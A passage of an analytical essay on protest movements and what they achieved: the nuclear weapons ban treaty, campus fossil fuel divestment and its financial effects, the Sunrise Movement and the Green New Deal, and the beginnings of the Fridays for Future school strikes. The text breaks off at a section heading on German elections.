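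NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports another criticism, that the ban is divisive and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The evidence for this is thin. The 2015 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty collapsed before the ban existed, and the 2026 dispute was about other things. The arsenals are also poor evidence that the ban backfired, because Russia's war in Ukraine, China's growing power and doubts about American protection would have pushed governments towards nuclear weapons anyway. But the arsenals do show that any stigma the ban has created is much weaker than those pressures.

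### Delegitimisation over decades

ICAN replies that the treaty is meant to delegitimise nuclear weapons and that this will take decades. In *One Year In* (2026), Sanders-Zakre and Shelden, both on ICAN's staff, argue that the treaty is strengthening norms against the weapons and building a framework for eliminating them. ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, told The Astana Times that the countries defending nuclear arsenals were a shrinking minority (*UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board*). The treaty's members ended their review conference by condemning "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026).

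The number of states opposed to the treaty remained at 44 in 2025. New support came from undecided countries, whose number fell from 17 in 2023 to 13 in 2025. Norwegian People's Aid points out that states have ratified the ban at about the same pace as they did the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty against biological weapons. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain belonged to both of those treaties from the day they took effect, so the similar pace is little evidence of whether the states opposed to the ban will eventually join it.

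There are small signs that the humanitarian frame has spread beyond the treaty's members. The draft that failed at the May review mentioned the harm that nuclear testing does to people and the environment, a first for such a document, according to IPS. It also kept a reference to the ban treaty, although few of the governments there commented on it.

The campaign's theory is that results will take decades, so it cannot be refuted after nine years, but it predicts some earlier changes, such as investors leaving and allies moving away from the nuclear umbrella. Investors left for several years and then returned, and the allies have moved closer to nuclear weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In his essay for the Kroc Institute, Cortright advises movements to combine a visionary goal with practical, achievable ones. ICAN did this while it was asking Austria and Mexico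 for a treaty. Its next practical goal, getting a first NATO member to join, needs a government willing to give up something it relies on.

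## Fossil fuel divestment on campus

Like ICAN, the student campaign for fossil fuel divestment tries to make an industry disreputable by persuading investors to leave it. Divestment means selling a company's shares or bonds, or refusing to buy them, for moral reasons. Students at a small American college began asking for it in 2011. Harvard agreed in 2021, and more than 1,700 institutions have made some kind of divestment commitment. Economists calculate that these sales barely affect the companies' finances. The political argument for divestment is stronger, but the evidence for it is mixed.

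### From Swarthmore to Harvard

Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania formed Swarthmore Mountain Justice in October 2010. Their campaign grew out of a trip to West Virginia, where they saw the damage from blasting the tops off mountains to reach coal. In spring 2011 they began pressing the college to sell its holdings in the 16 largest fossil fuel companies, according to Raji (2014), in *Timeline*. They modeled the campaign on the 1980s movement to divest from companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. Swarthmore had joined that movement, but Swat Divest's *History* reports that in 1991 the college's board of managers decided to judge investments by financial return alone. That policy ruled out a similar divestment from fossil fuels.

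The climate group 350.org took up fossil fuel divestment in 2012. Its founder, the writer Bill McKibben, argued in *Rolling Stone* that most known reserves of coal, oil and gas had to stay in the ground, and toured the country that autumn to recruit students. 350.org asked institutions to stop new fossil fuel investments immediately and to sell the ones they had within five years. By 2015 the movement had reached about 400 campuses, according to Truthout (2015).

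Swarthmore's board refused to divest from fossil fuels in 2013. In spring 2015 students held a 32-day sit-in, the faculty voted for divestment, and alumni delivered 360 pledges to withhold donations. The board refused again, saying that lower returns would mean "difficult budget choices" (The Washington Times (2015)). Two years later a student referendum and a faculty resolution were for partial divestment only, and the board rejected that too.

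Harvard was especially important to the campaign because other institutions had followed it before. In 1986 it sold shares in companies operating in South Africa, and in 1990 it sold nearly $58 million of tobacco investments. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), a University of Oxford study, reports that earlier researchers saw such decisions by prominent American universities as a tipping point. In September 2021, after a nine-year student campaign, Harvard's president, Lawrence Bacow, said the university would let its fossil fuel investments expire. Boston University, the University of Minnesota and the MacArthur Foundation made similar announcements afterwards.

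Harvard's managers reported that funds focused on fossil fuel exploration and development made up less than 2 per cent of the endowment in the 2023 fiscal year. They published no climate report in 2025, and their October 2026 update left the figure out, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Resumes Climate Updates After Skipping Report Last Year* (2026). Hernandez, Mancini and Santelli (2026), the students who now lead the campaign, accuse Harvard of having "effectively gone back on its word" in *Harvard Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment. Has It Kept Its Promise?* Outsiders can no longer check whether Harvard has started buying fossil fuel investments again, though the missing figure does not prove that it has. The Freeze campaign insisted that each superpower be able to verify the other's actions. Students who win a promise from a university need a similar way to check that it is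 kept, because they graduate within four years.

### Why students chose their own universities

When the campaign began, Congress had just failed to pass a climate bill. A Swarthmore student wrote in Common Dreams (2013) that there was "no time to wait for government policies to change", and that state power would not shift until people put pressure on it. Students have almost no influence over senators, but their college's trustees meet on campus and depend on the goodwill of students, staff and donors.

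A divestment campaign can also tell whether it has won, because a board either agrees to sell or does not. The Freeze's supporters could not easily tell whether they had won after reading 152 lines of a House resolution.

Student turnover did less damage to the divestment campaign than it usually does to student campaigns. Truthout described four years as the "death knell" of student organising, but the demand for divestment was simple enough for a new class to pick up. After a refusal in 2013, the next students asked again in 2015. The campaign at Harvard outlasted two full generations of undergraduates.

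Faculty and alumni were the most useful allies. Professors could pass resolutions that a board found awkward to ignore, and alumni could stop donating. Students usually had to persuade endowment managers. Some investors acted early, including Storebrand, a Scandinavian firm managing $74 billion, which had begun selling coal shares by 2013. Campaigners now also argue that fossil fuel shares have lowered portfolio returns over the past decade. That may persuade a manager who cares only about returns, but it also gives the same manager a reason to buy the shares back when oil prices rise.

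A university cannot pass a carbon tax or close a coal mine, so a campus divestment win helps the climate only if it affects fossil fuel companies' money or political power.

### What $40 trillion measures

The *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database*, from the environmental group Stand.earth, lists 1,731 institutions with about $40.76 trillion. Stand.earth told CleanTechnica (*Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment*, 2025) that the figure is the total assets managed by institutions "committed to some level of fossil fuel divestment". It is not the amount they have withdrawn from fossil fuels. The database includes partial commitments and promises to drop only coal, so a pension fund with $100 billion that promises to sell $1 billion of coal shares adds $100 billion to the total.

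The Oxford study found that university endowments and public pension funds typically held 2 to 5 per cent of their assets in fossil fuel shares. If all 1,731 institutions had held that much and sold all those shares, the sales would have totalled between $0.8 trillion and $2 trillion. The real figure must be lower, since many promised to sell less.

Growth has also slowed. Since October 2021, when the campaign counted 1,485 institutions with $39.2 trillion in assets, the number of institutions has risen by 17 per cent and total assets by only 4 per cent. Most of the very large investors willing to commit had probably done so by then.

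### The effect on a company's cost of capital

A university that sells shares in an oil company sells them to another investor, and the company neither gains nor loses any cash. Finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen identify two ways the sale could still matter. The new owners might press the company to behave better, but they probably care less about the climate than the sellers did. Or the sale might lower the share price enough to increase the company's *cost of capital*, the return it must offer investors to raise money. A company goes ahead with a project only if it expects to earn more than that return, so a higher cost of capital means fewer new wells.

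Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate the size of this effect with a short formula:

change in cost of capital ≈ *m* × *v* × *d* / (1 − *d*) × (1 − *r*²)

Here *m* is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, about 6 per cent a year. The targeted companies' share of the stock market is *v*, 27 per cent. The fraction of investors' money that avoids those companies is *d*, 2 per cent. The correlation between the returns on targeted shares and on all the others is *r*, 0.93. The calculation is therefore

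6% × 27% × 0.02/0.98 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%

or a little under half a basis point, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. (They report 0.44.) For a project costing $1 billion, this raises the profit needed each year by about $44,000.

The effect is so small partly because few investors divest. If 2 per cent of the money leaves, the other 98 per cent has to absorb only slightly more of the unwanted shares. The returns of large groups of "clean" and "dirty" shares are also highly correlated, so other investors will swap one for the other in return for a tiny discount. If the returns were uncorrelated, the same sales would have more than seven times the effect.

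Raising *d* to 33 per cent, the highest estimate from the ethical investment industry, gives about 11 basis points, or $1.1 million a year on the same project. More than 80 per cent of investors would have to refuse the shares to add a full percentage point. Market data are consistent with the formula: when a company joined an index of socially responsible firms, its share price rose by about 0.24 per cent, a statistically insignificant change.

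The companies targeted in this calculation are all those that fail an index provider's general ethical screen, not only fossil fuel producers. A calculation for fossil fuels alone would use a smaller *v*, which lowers the result, and probably a lower *r*, which raises it. Berk and van Binsbergen's alternative, with 18 per cent and a correlation of 0.8, gives only 0.79 basis points. Much the same calculation would apply to a campaign asking universities to sell shares in AI companies.

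A more serious limitation is that the formula covers shares but not loans. Ansar and colleagues think lending is easier to restrict because a few large banks dominate it. They also think coal companies are more exposed to divestment than oil companies because fewer investors trade their shares. A study of more than 30 countries by Cojoianu and colleagues found that divestment commitments were associated with less finance for domestic oil and gas companies. But banks in countries with strong divestment movements lent more to foreign oil and gas companies, and total finance for the industry rose.

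Berk and van Binsbergen advise ethical investors to keep their shares, buy more and use the votes to change how companies are run. This is sound advice for a large pension fund, but a single college owns too little of any oil company to change its policies by voting. For most students, the realistic choice was between divesting and doing nothing with the endowment.

### Stigma and the wider debate

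McKibben told WHYY in *Students waiting for change where the divestment movement was born* that the point of divestment was "politically bankrupting" fossil fuel companies, so that politicians would find their donations as embarrassing as tobacco money. He never claimed that selling shares would ruin the companies.

Ansar and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2013. They expected the direct financial effects to be small and called stigma the "most far-reaching threat" to the industry. In their account, politicians, suppliers and job applicants begin to avoid a stigmatised company. A carbon tax or a drilling ban then looks more likely, and even investors who do not care about the climate lower their forecasts of the company's earnings. To show how large the effect could be, they compare Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, with ExxonMobil. In 2013 Rosneft produced slightly more oil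 but was worth $88 billion, while ExxonMobil was worth $407 billion. They attribute the gap to Rosneft's reputation for bad governance, though the cause may be better described as investors' fear of the Russian state.

"Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign" reports that campaigners won restrictive laws against the target in almost every earlier divestment campaign it reviewed. The United States passed sanctions on South Africa in 1986, for example. This is the paper's main evidence that divestment leads to regulation, but public hostility to an industry would lead to both, so the pattern does not show that one caused the other. Only about 80 of the more than 1,000 institutions that could have divested from tobacco ever did so substantially, and the lawsuits and health warnings against smoking hardly depended on them.

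Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied whether divestment affected public debate. They used software to map which people and ideas appeared together in about 42,000 articles on climate change, published in 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015, and scored each idea by how central it was to the map. University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* reports that the scores for traditionally liberal climate issues rose by 97 per cent on average, and the score for a carbon tax by 134 per cent. The scores for the liberal issues rose steeply from 2012 into 2013, soon after 350.org launched its divestment campaign.

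Schifeling and Hoffman interpret this as a positive radical flank effect, which other researchers have since tested in experiments on disruptive protest. Next to a demand to abolish the fossil fuel industry, a carbon tax looked moderate. Journalists and investors also translated McKibben's argument into financial language, calling reserves that companies could never burn "stranded assets". The governor of the Bank of England soon warned about these assets, which gave the campaign an elite ally that students could not have recruited directly. Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism itself, had far less influence on the coverage. Schifeling and Hoffman suspect that business readers had no way to translate its argument into financial terms.

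The study has no comparison group, so other events could explain part of the change. For example, Hurricane Sandy, which flooded New York in October 2012, may partly explain why severe weather was among the topics that became more central. *The McKibben effect* (Roberts, 2017) also points out that the data cover only the United States and end before the 2016 election. Coverage of a carbon tax increased, but Congress did not pass one.

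The most direct test of divestment's effect on public opinion is *Fossil Fuel Divestment and Public Climate Change Policy Preferences* (Schwartz, Lendway and Nuri, 2023), which reports four survey experiments with nearly 4,000 people in the United States, India and South Africa. In three, participants read an invented news report about 1,000 organisations considering divestment and were randomly assigned a version in which the organisations did or did not divest. In the fourth, some Americans watched one of 350.org's videos. People who learned of the divestments generally believed that divestment was becoming more common, but they were no more likely to support climate policies and did not consistently think worse of fossil fuel companies.

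One article or video is a much weaker influence than years of campaigning, and well-known names such as Harvard might have more effect than unnamed organisations. Both studies can also be right, since divestment may have changed what editors, regulators and investors discussed without changing what voters wanted.

### The Texas boycott law

Texas responded to divestment with Senate Bill 13, a 2021 law that barred state funds from investing in companies that "boycott" energy companies. A company on the state's list had 90 days to stop, or the funds generally had to sell its shares. The law also required companies with ten or more employees to certify that they would not boycott fossil fuel companies if they wanted public contracts worth over $100,000 (Fenwick). Several other states passed similar laws.

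The governor signed the Texas law three months before Harvard's decision, so it was not a response to Harvard. It targeted banks and asset managers with climate policies, and several major ones lost access to state business. The law was still a backfire for the student campaign, which depends on other investors following the universities, because a bank that publicly avoided coal now risked losing customers far richer than any college.

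The American Sustainable Business Council sued over the Texas law in 2024. In February 2026, federal judge Alan Albright ruled that the law violated the First Amendment by punishing companies for "all manner of protected expression concerning fossil fuels" (Bloomberg Law, *Texas’ Fossil Fuel Investment Boycott Ban Struck Down by Judge*, 2026). He also found its definition of a boycott unconstitutionally vague. His order permanently blocks enforcement unless a higher court reverses it. The decision could make it harder for legislators elsewhere to write a law that survives a challenge, but it binds only Texas officials, so opponents of the other states' laws have to sue separately.

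## The Sunrise Movement and the Green New Deal

Several founders of the Sunrise Movement had run campus divestment campaigns and concluded that only the federal government could cut emissions fast enough. Sunrise launched in 2017 and set out to make the Democratic Party adopt a large climate programme. By 2020 the party's presidential candidate was running on one, and in 2022 a Democratic Congress passed the largest climate law in American history. In 2025 a Republican Congress repealed much of it.

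### Disrupt, vote, disrupt, vote

Sunrise's twelve founders, most of them under 30, expected to spend their first years pressuring a President Hillary Clinton. Donald Trump's victory in 2016 ended that plan. Co-founder Varshini Prakash told the website Waging Nonviolence that no amount of public opinion would make a Republican government act on climate, so they had to learn to win elections. She summed up the next four years as "disrupt, vote, disrupt, vote".

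Sunrise's founders learned their methods from Momentum, a training programme for organisers. According to The New Republic's *The Story Behind the Green New Deal's Meteoric Rise*, Momentum taught that unions and community groups win small gains through patient organising, that mass protests win attention and then fade, and that a good movement combines the two approaches. For six months before the 2018 midterm elections, Sunrise housed dozens of young people together in important House districts. They campaigned for some Democrats and risked arrest protesting against others.

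In *Understanding Sunrise, Part 1*, William Lawrence (2022), another founder, explains why the founders chose one party. They had read research on how a small, organised faction can change a whole party's priorities, and had watched Senator Bernie Sanders do it in 2016. They planned to help elect a few allies so that other Democrats would worry about primary challenges.

The founders also tied climate policy to jobs. Prakash wanted activists to ask people whether they wanted clean air and millions of new jobs, instead of whether they believed in climate change. Lawrence adds that campaigners in poor and black neighbourhoods had objected to earlier climate bills, which threatened to concentrate pollution where they lived. A plan that ignored such people could provoke a grassroots backlash.

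All this was called the Green New Deal, after Franklin Roosevelt's programmes of the 1930s. Lawrence says that Sunrise kept it vague on purpose, so that unions, racial justice groups and environmentalists could all see their own hopes in it. Supporters of the Nuclear Freeze, by contrast, could state their whole demand in a sentence.

### The sit-in and the resolution

On 13 November 2018, a week after Democrats won back the House of Representatives, more than 150 protesters marched on the office of Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader. Pelosi was an ally who had pushed a bill to limit emissions through the House in 2009, despite warnings that it could cost her the majority. According to The Intercept's *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Joins Environmental Activists in Protest* (2018), the protesters wanted a new select committee that would draw up a ten-year plan for a carbon-neutral economy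 and have real power to write legislation. They also wanted Democratic leaders to refuse donations from fossil fuel companies.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, newly elected to Congress from New York, joined the protest at Nancy Pelosi's office. Police arrested 51 people after she had left (Parkinson, 2018, *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez opens freshman orientation by leading protest at Nancy Pelosi's office*). Pelosi's staff replied that Pelosi already agreed with the protesters. Ocasio-Cortez accepted this and said the aim was to make climate a priority, because it always sank to the bottom of the list. Pelosi had a reason to listen, since she was running for speaker and could lose only about 20 Democratic votes and still win.

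Sunrise returned in December with more than 1,000 young people, and police arrested 143 of them, according to Sunrise Movement's *Past actions*. The House created a climate committee in 2019 but gave it no power to write laws or compel witnesses. Gamson would have called that co-optation if the protesters had gained nothing else. But Prakash told Mother Jones that 5,000 articles about climate change appeared within two days of the first sit-in. Sunrise soon claimed 15,000 members, and it had local groups ready to recruit people who read the articles.

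On 7 February 2019, Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Green New Deal resolution. The House version, *H. Res. 109* (2019), called for a ten-year national mobilisation to reach net-zero emissions, create millions of well-paid jobs and upgrade every building in the country. It also covered matters far from energy, including health care and a guaranteed job, as Planetizen noted. The resolution was non-binding. All 102 of its House supporters were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HR109* (2019), and it died in committee.

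Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, wrote his own version, which would have made the Green New Deal the policy of the United States, and forced a vote on 26 March, before any hearing. Inside Climate News' *Senate's Green New Deal Vote* explains that he hoped to divide the Democrats, six of whom were running for president and had endorsed Markey's text. No senator voted for McConnell's version, 43 Democrats voted "present" in protest, and 57 senators voted against it, including four members of the Democratic caucus. The same day, President Trump told Republican senators to keep talking about the Green New Deal because he thought it would help them in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most Democrats vote 'present' on Green New Deal*.

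The plan's vagueness had helped Sunrise recruit allies, but it also let opponents define the plan. Angus King, an independent senator who voted no, thought it unrealistic to make electricity carbon-free in ten years. Inside Climate News pointed out that the resolution set no such deadline, though it did list 100 per cent clean power among the goals of a ten-year mobilisation, so his reading was natural. Courthouse News reported that commentators on Fox News, a conservative cable channel, claimed the plan would abolish aeroplanes, nuclear energy and steak.

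### How Republican support collapsed

Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities were polling voters as this unfolded. *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) compares two surveys of about 1,000 registered voters each. In the first, from late 2018, 82 per cent had heard nothing about the Green New Deal, but 81 per cent supported it after reading a one-paragraph description. By April 2019, 59 per cent had heard of it. Support among Democrats had barely changed, but Republicans had turned against it, according to Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?*

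| Republicans who supported the Green New Deal | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderates | 75 | 64 |
| Conservatives | 57 | 32 |
| Watched Fox News more than once a week | 54 | 22 |
| Watched Fox News less often or never | 71 | 56 |

In the week before the Senate vote, Fox News ran more prime-time segments on the plan than CNN and MSNBC combined. Among Republicans, those who had heard most about the plan liked it least. Gustafson and colleagues call this a "Fox News effect", and it remained after they controlled for other explanations. They concede that regular Fox viewers may follow politics more closely and so may also have heard criticism elsewhere.

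Fox News probably does not explain most of the fall in Republican support. Regular viewers made up about 35 per cent of Republicans. If their support had dropped by only the 15 points seen among other Republicans, the overall fall would have been 15 points instead of about 21. Fox may have caused some of those 15 points too, since its stories reach people who rarely watch it. But Republican politicians were also attacking the plan, and voters were learning who had proposed it.

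The starting figure was also a weak measure of support for the resolution. The paragraph that respondents read in December described clean electricity, better infrastructure and job training, but the resolution two months later asked for much more. Another poll, KFF's *The Kaiser Family Foundation/Washington Post Climate Change Survey*, found that Americans liked many of the plan's goals but opposed the extra federal spending it would probably need.

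The name "Green New Deal" had become a problem by 2021. Kathryn McConnell (2022), in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, asked 1,203 people in the rural West about a policy to cut greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs and invest in infrastructure. She told a randomly chosen group that it was called the Green New Deal, which lowered average support by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.93 points among Republicans. Mentioning local wildfires and drought did not reliably restore support. Only about 1 per cent of the people she contacted responded, which weakens estimates of opinion across the region more than it weakens the comparison between random groups.

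In her control group, where the policy had no name attached, Democrats rated it 6.2 out of 7 and Republicans 3.2, which is below neutral. The label widened a gap that was already very large.

### Biden's platform and the Inflation Reduction Act

Sunrise endorsed Sanders for president in 2020, but he lost to Joe Biden. Biden needed Sanders's voters, so they set up joint policy task forces. Ocasio-Cortez and former secretary of state John Kerry led the climate task force, which included Prakash. It recommended carbon-free electricity by 2035 and net-zero emissions from all new buildings by 2030, according to Axios' *Democrats seem aligned on climate policy, at least for the moment* (2020). Biden's existing plan had no target date for carbon-free electricity, as E&E News' *Biden has a new climate road map. Here's what's missing* noted.

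Within a week Biden adopted the 2035 date. He also proposed spending $2 trillion over four years, up from $1.7 trillion over a decade in his plan of the previous summer. Holland & Knight (2020) read this as an attempt to unite the party's base before the election. Prakash credited her generation, which had "relentlessly pressured the Democratic establishment" (Sunrise Movement (2020)). The order of events supports her claim, though Sunrise did not invent the policy. Jay Inslee, the governor of Washington state, had already run for president on clean electricity by 2035.

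Congress took two years to turn the platform into law and dropped much of it. In 2021 Senate Democrats put a Clean Electricity Performance Program into their $3.5 trillion budget plan. *A Roadmap to 100% Clean Electricity by 2035* (Stokes, Ricketts and Quinn, 2021) describes the program as a way to reach the 2035 goal. Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from the coal state of West Virginia, refused to support it, which was enough to block it in a Senate split 50–50. The Inflation Reduction Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, kept the subsidies. Its sponsors estimated the energy and climate spending at about $369 billion over ten years, mostly tax credits for wind and solar farms, batteries, electric cars and the factories that make them.

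The act kept the link between climate and jobs, because developers of large projects generally got the full credit only if they paid prevailing local wages and trained apprentices. It left out the 2035 requirement, guaranteed jobs, and a Civilian Climate Corps to employ young people, which Sunrise had badly wanted. It also required the government to offer new oil and gas leases before granting certain wind and solar leases.

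Senate procedure explains most of the Inflation Reduction Act's form. No Republican voted for it, and it passed 51 to 50 on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Democrats could avoid the usual 60-vote threshold only by using budget reconciliation, a procedure largely limited to taxes and spending. Any climate law they passed that year would therefore have consisted mainly of subsidies that Senator Joe Manchin could accept. Congress had been giving tax credits for wind power since 1992, so the idea of subsidizing clean energy predated Sunrise's sit-in.

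Sunrise has a better claim to have influenced how much Democrats cared about climate. Lawrence recalls that moderate Democrats did not seem to treat it as a top issue in 2018, and that by 2020 most of the party's congressional candidates ranked it in their top three. He has a stake in this account, but he also credits fires, floods and the school strikes. He admits that Sunrise had depended on Sanders more than its leaders realised, and that many young activists stopped campaigning when Sanders lost. In March 2022, five months before the law passed, he described the movement as "floundering". Whatever Sunrise contributed came mostly before the end of 2020, and legislators, lobbyists and policy experts did the rest.

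### What the 2025 law repealed

On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that Republicans had passed by the same procedure and the same 51–50 Senate margin. It ended tax credits for electric cars that September and those for rooftop solar panels and home insulation at the end of the year. New wind and solar farms had to start construction by July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for tax credits. The law also took back grant money that agencies had not yet committed.

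Many Democrats had expected the subsidies to survive because much of the money was going to factories in Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans did sign a letter asking their leaders to keep the energy credits, but almost all of them then voted for the law. Voting against the president's main bill could have ended their careers, even though the factories gave them a reason to support the credits.

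The credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, large batteries and carbon capture mostly survived, though with new restrictions on Chinese suppliers. Nuclear power and carbon capture had Republican support before the Inflation Reduction Act. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska named them as the steps she would back when she opposed the Green New Deal in 2019. The credits that survived were largely for technologies that some Republicans wanted for their own reasons.

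A law that one party passes alone can still be worth having. The solar farms and battery plants that companies built between 2022 and 2025 are still there, and no bipartisan bill of that size was on offer. But any campaign that wins through a 51–50 vote should expect its opponents to use the same procedure when they have the votes. It therefore matters most to quickly get things that are hard to undo, such as factories, because opponents can easily undo a rule or a subsidy with years left to run.

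### Was the partisan split avoidable?

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that climate policy did not have to become partisan. In AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, he points out that the environment divides Americans by party more than other issues do, more than it divides people in other countries, and more than it did in the 1980s, when environmentalism was a bipartisan cause. He reasons that broad forces such as ideology would have produced the same split elsewhere, so the cause must be the decisions of particular people.

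In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger thinks environmentalists' main mistake was to ally with Al Gore and the Democrats without also courting rising Republicans. He says this partisanship did not make environmentalism more popular and made laws harder to pass. He also says environmentalists backed badly designed proposals and lost, citing a 1993 energy tax with exemptions for favoured industries and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, whose approach the Senate had already unanimously rejected. He advises activists to seek allies in both parties, even after a split begins, and to avoid taking positions on unrelated issues.

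His inference from other countries is the weak point. A cause can be both structural and peculiar to the United States. The country has a huge fossil fuel industry, expensive elections and only two parties, so an industry that loses one party's support needs to win over only the other. Australia, another large fossil fuel producer, has had a similar fight, and a conservative government there repealed the carbon tax in 2014. *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes "critical flaws" in the study and says the reviewer would have rejected it as a conference paper.

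Industry lobbying is the best-known rival explanation. Kathryn McConnell cites a large literature on how companies, foundations and lobby groups spread climate misinformation. Heninger accepts that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks were more to blame than environmentalists, whose choices he emphasises because activists can control them. But he notes that in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism. Republicans had won the House the year before while campaigning against the energy tax. Their opposition to taxes seems to have come first, and organised doubt about the science gave them a better argument for it.

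The effects of party sorting are harder to separate from the effects of activism. Many Republicans who cared about the environment in 1990 have since died, changed their minds or left the party, so polls of Republicans then and now partly compare different people. But sorting happened on most issues, so it cannot by itself explain why the environment became more partisan than the others.

There is also evidence that some Republicans remained persuadable for a long time. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* cites an October 2013 survey in which 61 per cent of Republicans outside the Tea Party saw solid evidence of global warming, against 25 per cent of those inside it. Kathryn McConnell also cites research linking climate scepticism to news coverage that featured Democratic politicians, which is the mechanism Heninger has in mind. Energy companies would probably have fought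 any effective climate law and found most of their allies in the pro-business Republican Party, so some partisan gap was likely anyway, though its present size was not inevitable.

Sunrise went against nearly all of Heninger's advice. It chose one faction of one party, bundled climate with health care and guaranteed jobs, and gave its opponents an unfinished text to vote down. It has continued to widen its range, and in 2026 it organised against immigration enforcement in Minneapolis and protested against AI companies. Its founders could answer that the parties had split long before 2017, and that Trump had just announced he was leaving the Paris climate agreement. Courting Republicans in Congress would probably have won them very little by 2021.

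Young conservatives were a more realistic target. In a 2020 national survey of 6,531 people, reported in *Younger Americans are less politically polarized than older Americans about climate policies*, younger conservatives tended to support three climate policies more than older conservatives did, while liberals of all ages strongly supported them. A youth movement was unusually well placed to recruit young conservatives, but Sunrise had built its message around a political revolution that few of them wanted to join.

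## School strikes and youth climate lawsuits

The Sunrise Movement could threaten Democrats with primary challenges, but most of the pupils who began skipping school for the climate in 2018 were too young to vote. Their strikes started with one girl in Stockholm and brought out millions of people in September 2019. Researchers have studied the effects most closely in Germany, where the strikes seem to have won votes for the Green Party and the government tightened national climate targets after young people sued. Turnout never recovered after the pandemic, and governments have since loosened some climate rules.

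### From one striker to millions

On 20 August 2018 Greta Thunberg, aged 15, sat outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. She did this every school day for three weeks, until the general election, and posted about it on Instagram and Twitter. After the election she continued on Fridays. Pupils in other countries copied her, and the movement took the name Fridays for Future from one of its hashtags.

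A school strike costs nothing, so it is easy to copy, and it annoys adults enough to get into the news. In March 2019 Christian Lindner, who led Germany's liberal Free Democrats, said that climate policy was a matter for professionals. More than 20,000 scientists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland soon signed a statement that the pupils' concerns were justified. The scientists were the strikers' most useful elite allies, because their support made it hard for politicians to keep telling pupils to leave climate policy to the experts.

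Böken (2023), in *Global Networks, Local Protests*, studied how the strikes spread across Europe. He used the weather to test whether protests in one place led to protests in places with many social media ties to it. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure doubled the chance of a local protest the following week. On average, a week of protests led to protests in 0.28 other places. If each of those set off others at the same rate, the chain would die out after adding about 0.4 of a protest. Online contagion therefore made the movement bigger, but it probably could not have kept it growing without press coverage, Thunberg's speeches and organisers' global strike dates.

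The first of those global strikes took place on 15 March 2019. The University of Tartu's *Who follows in the steps of Greta Thunberg* gives more than one million participants at 2,200 events in 125 countries, while a team of protest researchers counted more than 1.6 million. The largest, from 20 to 27 September, drew 7.6 million participants to over 6,000 events in 185 countries, according to *Protest for a future II* by De Moor, Uba and colleagues.

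That total is uncertain because it covers a whole week, so it probably counts some people twice, and because it adds up local figures that can be very rough. The researchers' estimate for Berlin alone ranges from 100,000 to 270,000. They estimate about 250,000 people in New York and 136 in Oslo. Even at half the reported total, the protest would have been one of the largest ever held about the environment.

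By September, after organisers had asked adults to join, schoolchildren no longer made up most of the strikers. Almost a third of the demonstrators surveyed in 19 cities were 19 or younger, and nearly 60 per cent were female. Most of the adults had university degrees, and many of the young people had parents who did, so the movement drew heavily on families already likely to care about the climate.

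### "Unite behind the science" and six dated demands

The international movement's demands were very general. In March 2019 it asked governments to follow the 2015 Paris climate agreement and to "unite behind the science". That August, 400 activists from 38 countries met in Switzerland and agreed on the three demands in Fridays for Future's *Declaration of Lausanne* (2019): keep warming below 1.5 °C, ensure "climate justice and equity", and listen to the best available science.

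These demands could unite pupils in countries with very different politics, and few politicians wanted to argue against science. Governments can use climate science to estimate how much warming to expect from a given amount of emissions, but it doesn't determine who should pay for the cuts or whether to replace coal with reactors or wind farms. Almost any government could therefore claim to be listening to the science.

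The German branch went much further on 8 April 2019, when it published six demands drawn up with the help of climate scientists. DW's *Fridays for Future announces German climate goals* (2019) lists three for the 2030s and three for 2019. Clean Energy Wire, a news service on German energy policy, reported that the pupils had in mind a carbon price of 180 euros a tonne. Because the demands had dates and numbers, readers can check what became of them.

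| Demand of April 2019 | What the government adopted |
|---|---|
| Net-zero emissions by 2035 | Net zero by 2050 in the 2019 law, changed to 2045 in 2021 |
| An end to coal by 2030 | An end by 2038 at the latest |
| All energy from renewables by 2035 | 80 per cent of electricity by 2030 |
| No more fossil fuel subsidies, in 2019 | No general end to subsidies |
| A quarter of coal plants shut, in 2019 | Closures spread over many years |
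| A carbon price of 180 euros a tonne | 25 euros a tonne on heating and motor fuel from 2021 |

The government met none of the six demands in full. Its 2038 deadline for coal was the date a government-appointed panel had already recommended, according to Fox Business' *Young German activists demand earlier coal-burning deadline*. But Germany did adopt weaker versions of several demands, and such a list gives officials something to bargain down from.

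The pupils were uneasy about making demands. Linus Steinmetz, one of their representatives, said they would rather "simply leave it to the adults", according to The Western Journal. They had good reason, since a teenager who names a carbon price has to defend it against economists. By contrast, the Freeze campaign's demand was simple enough for its supporters to explain, but Congress could dilute it.

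### What the strikes did to German elections

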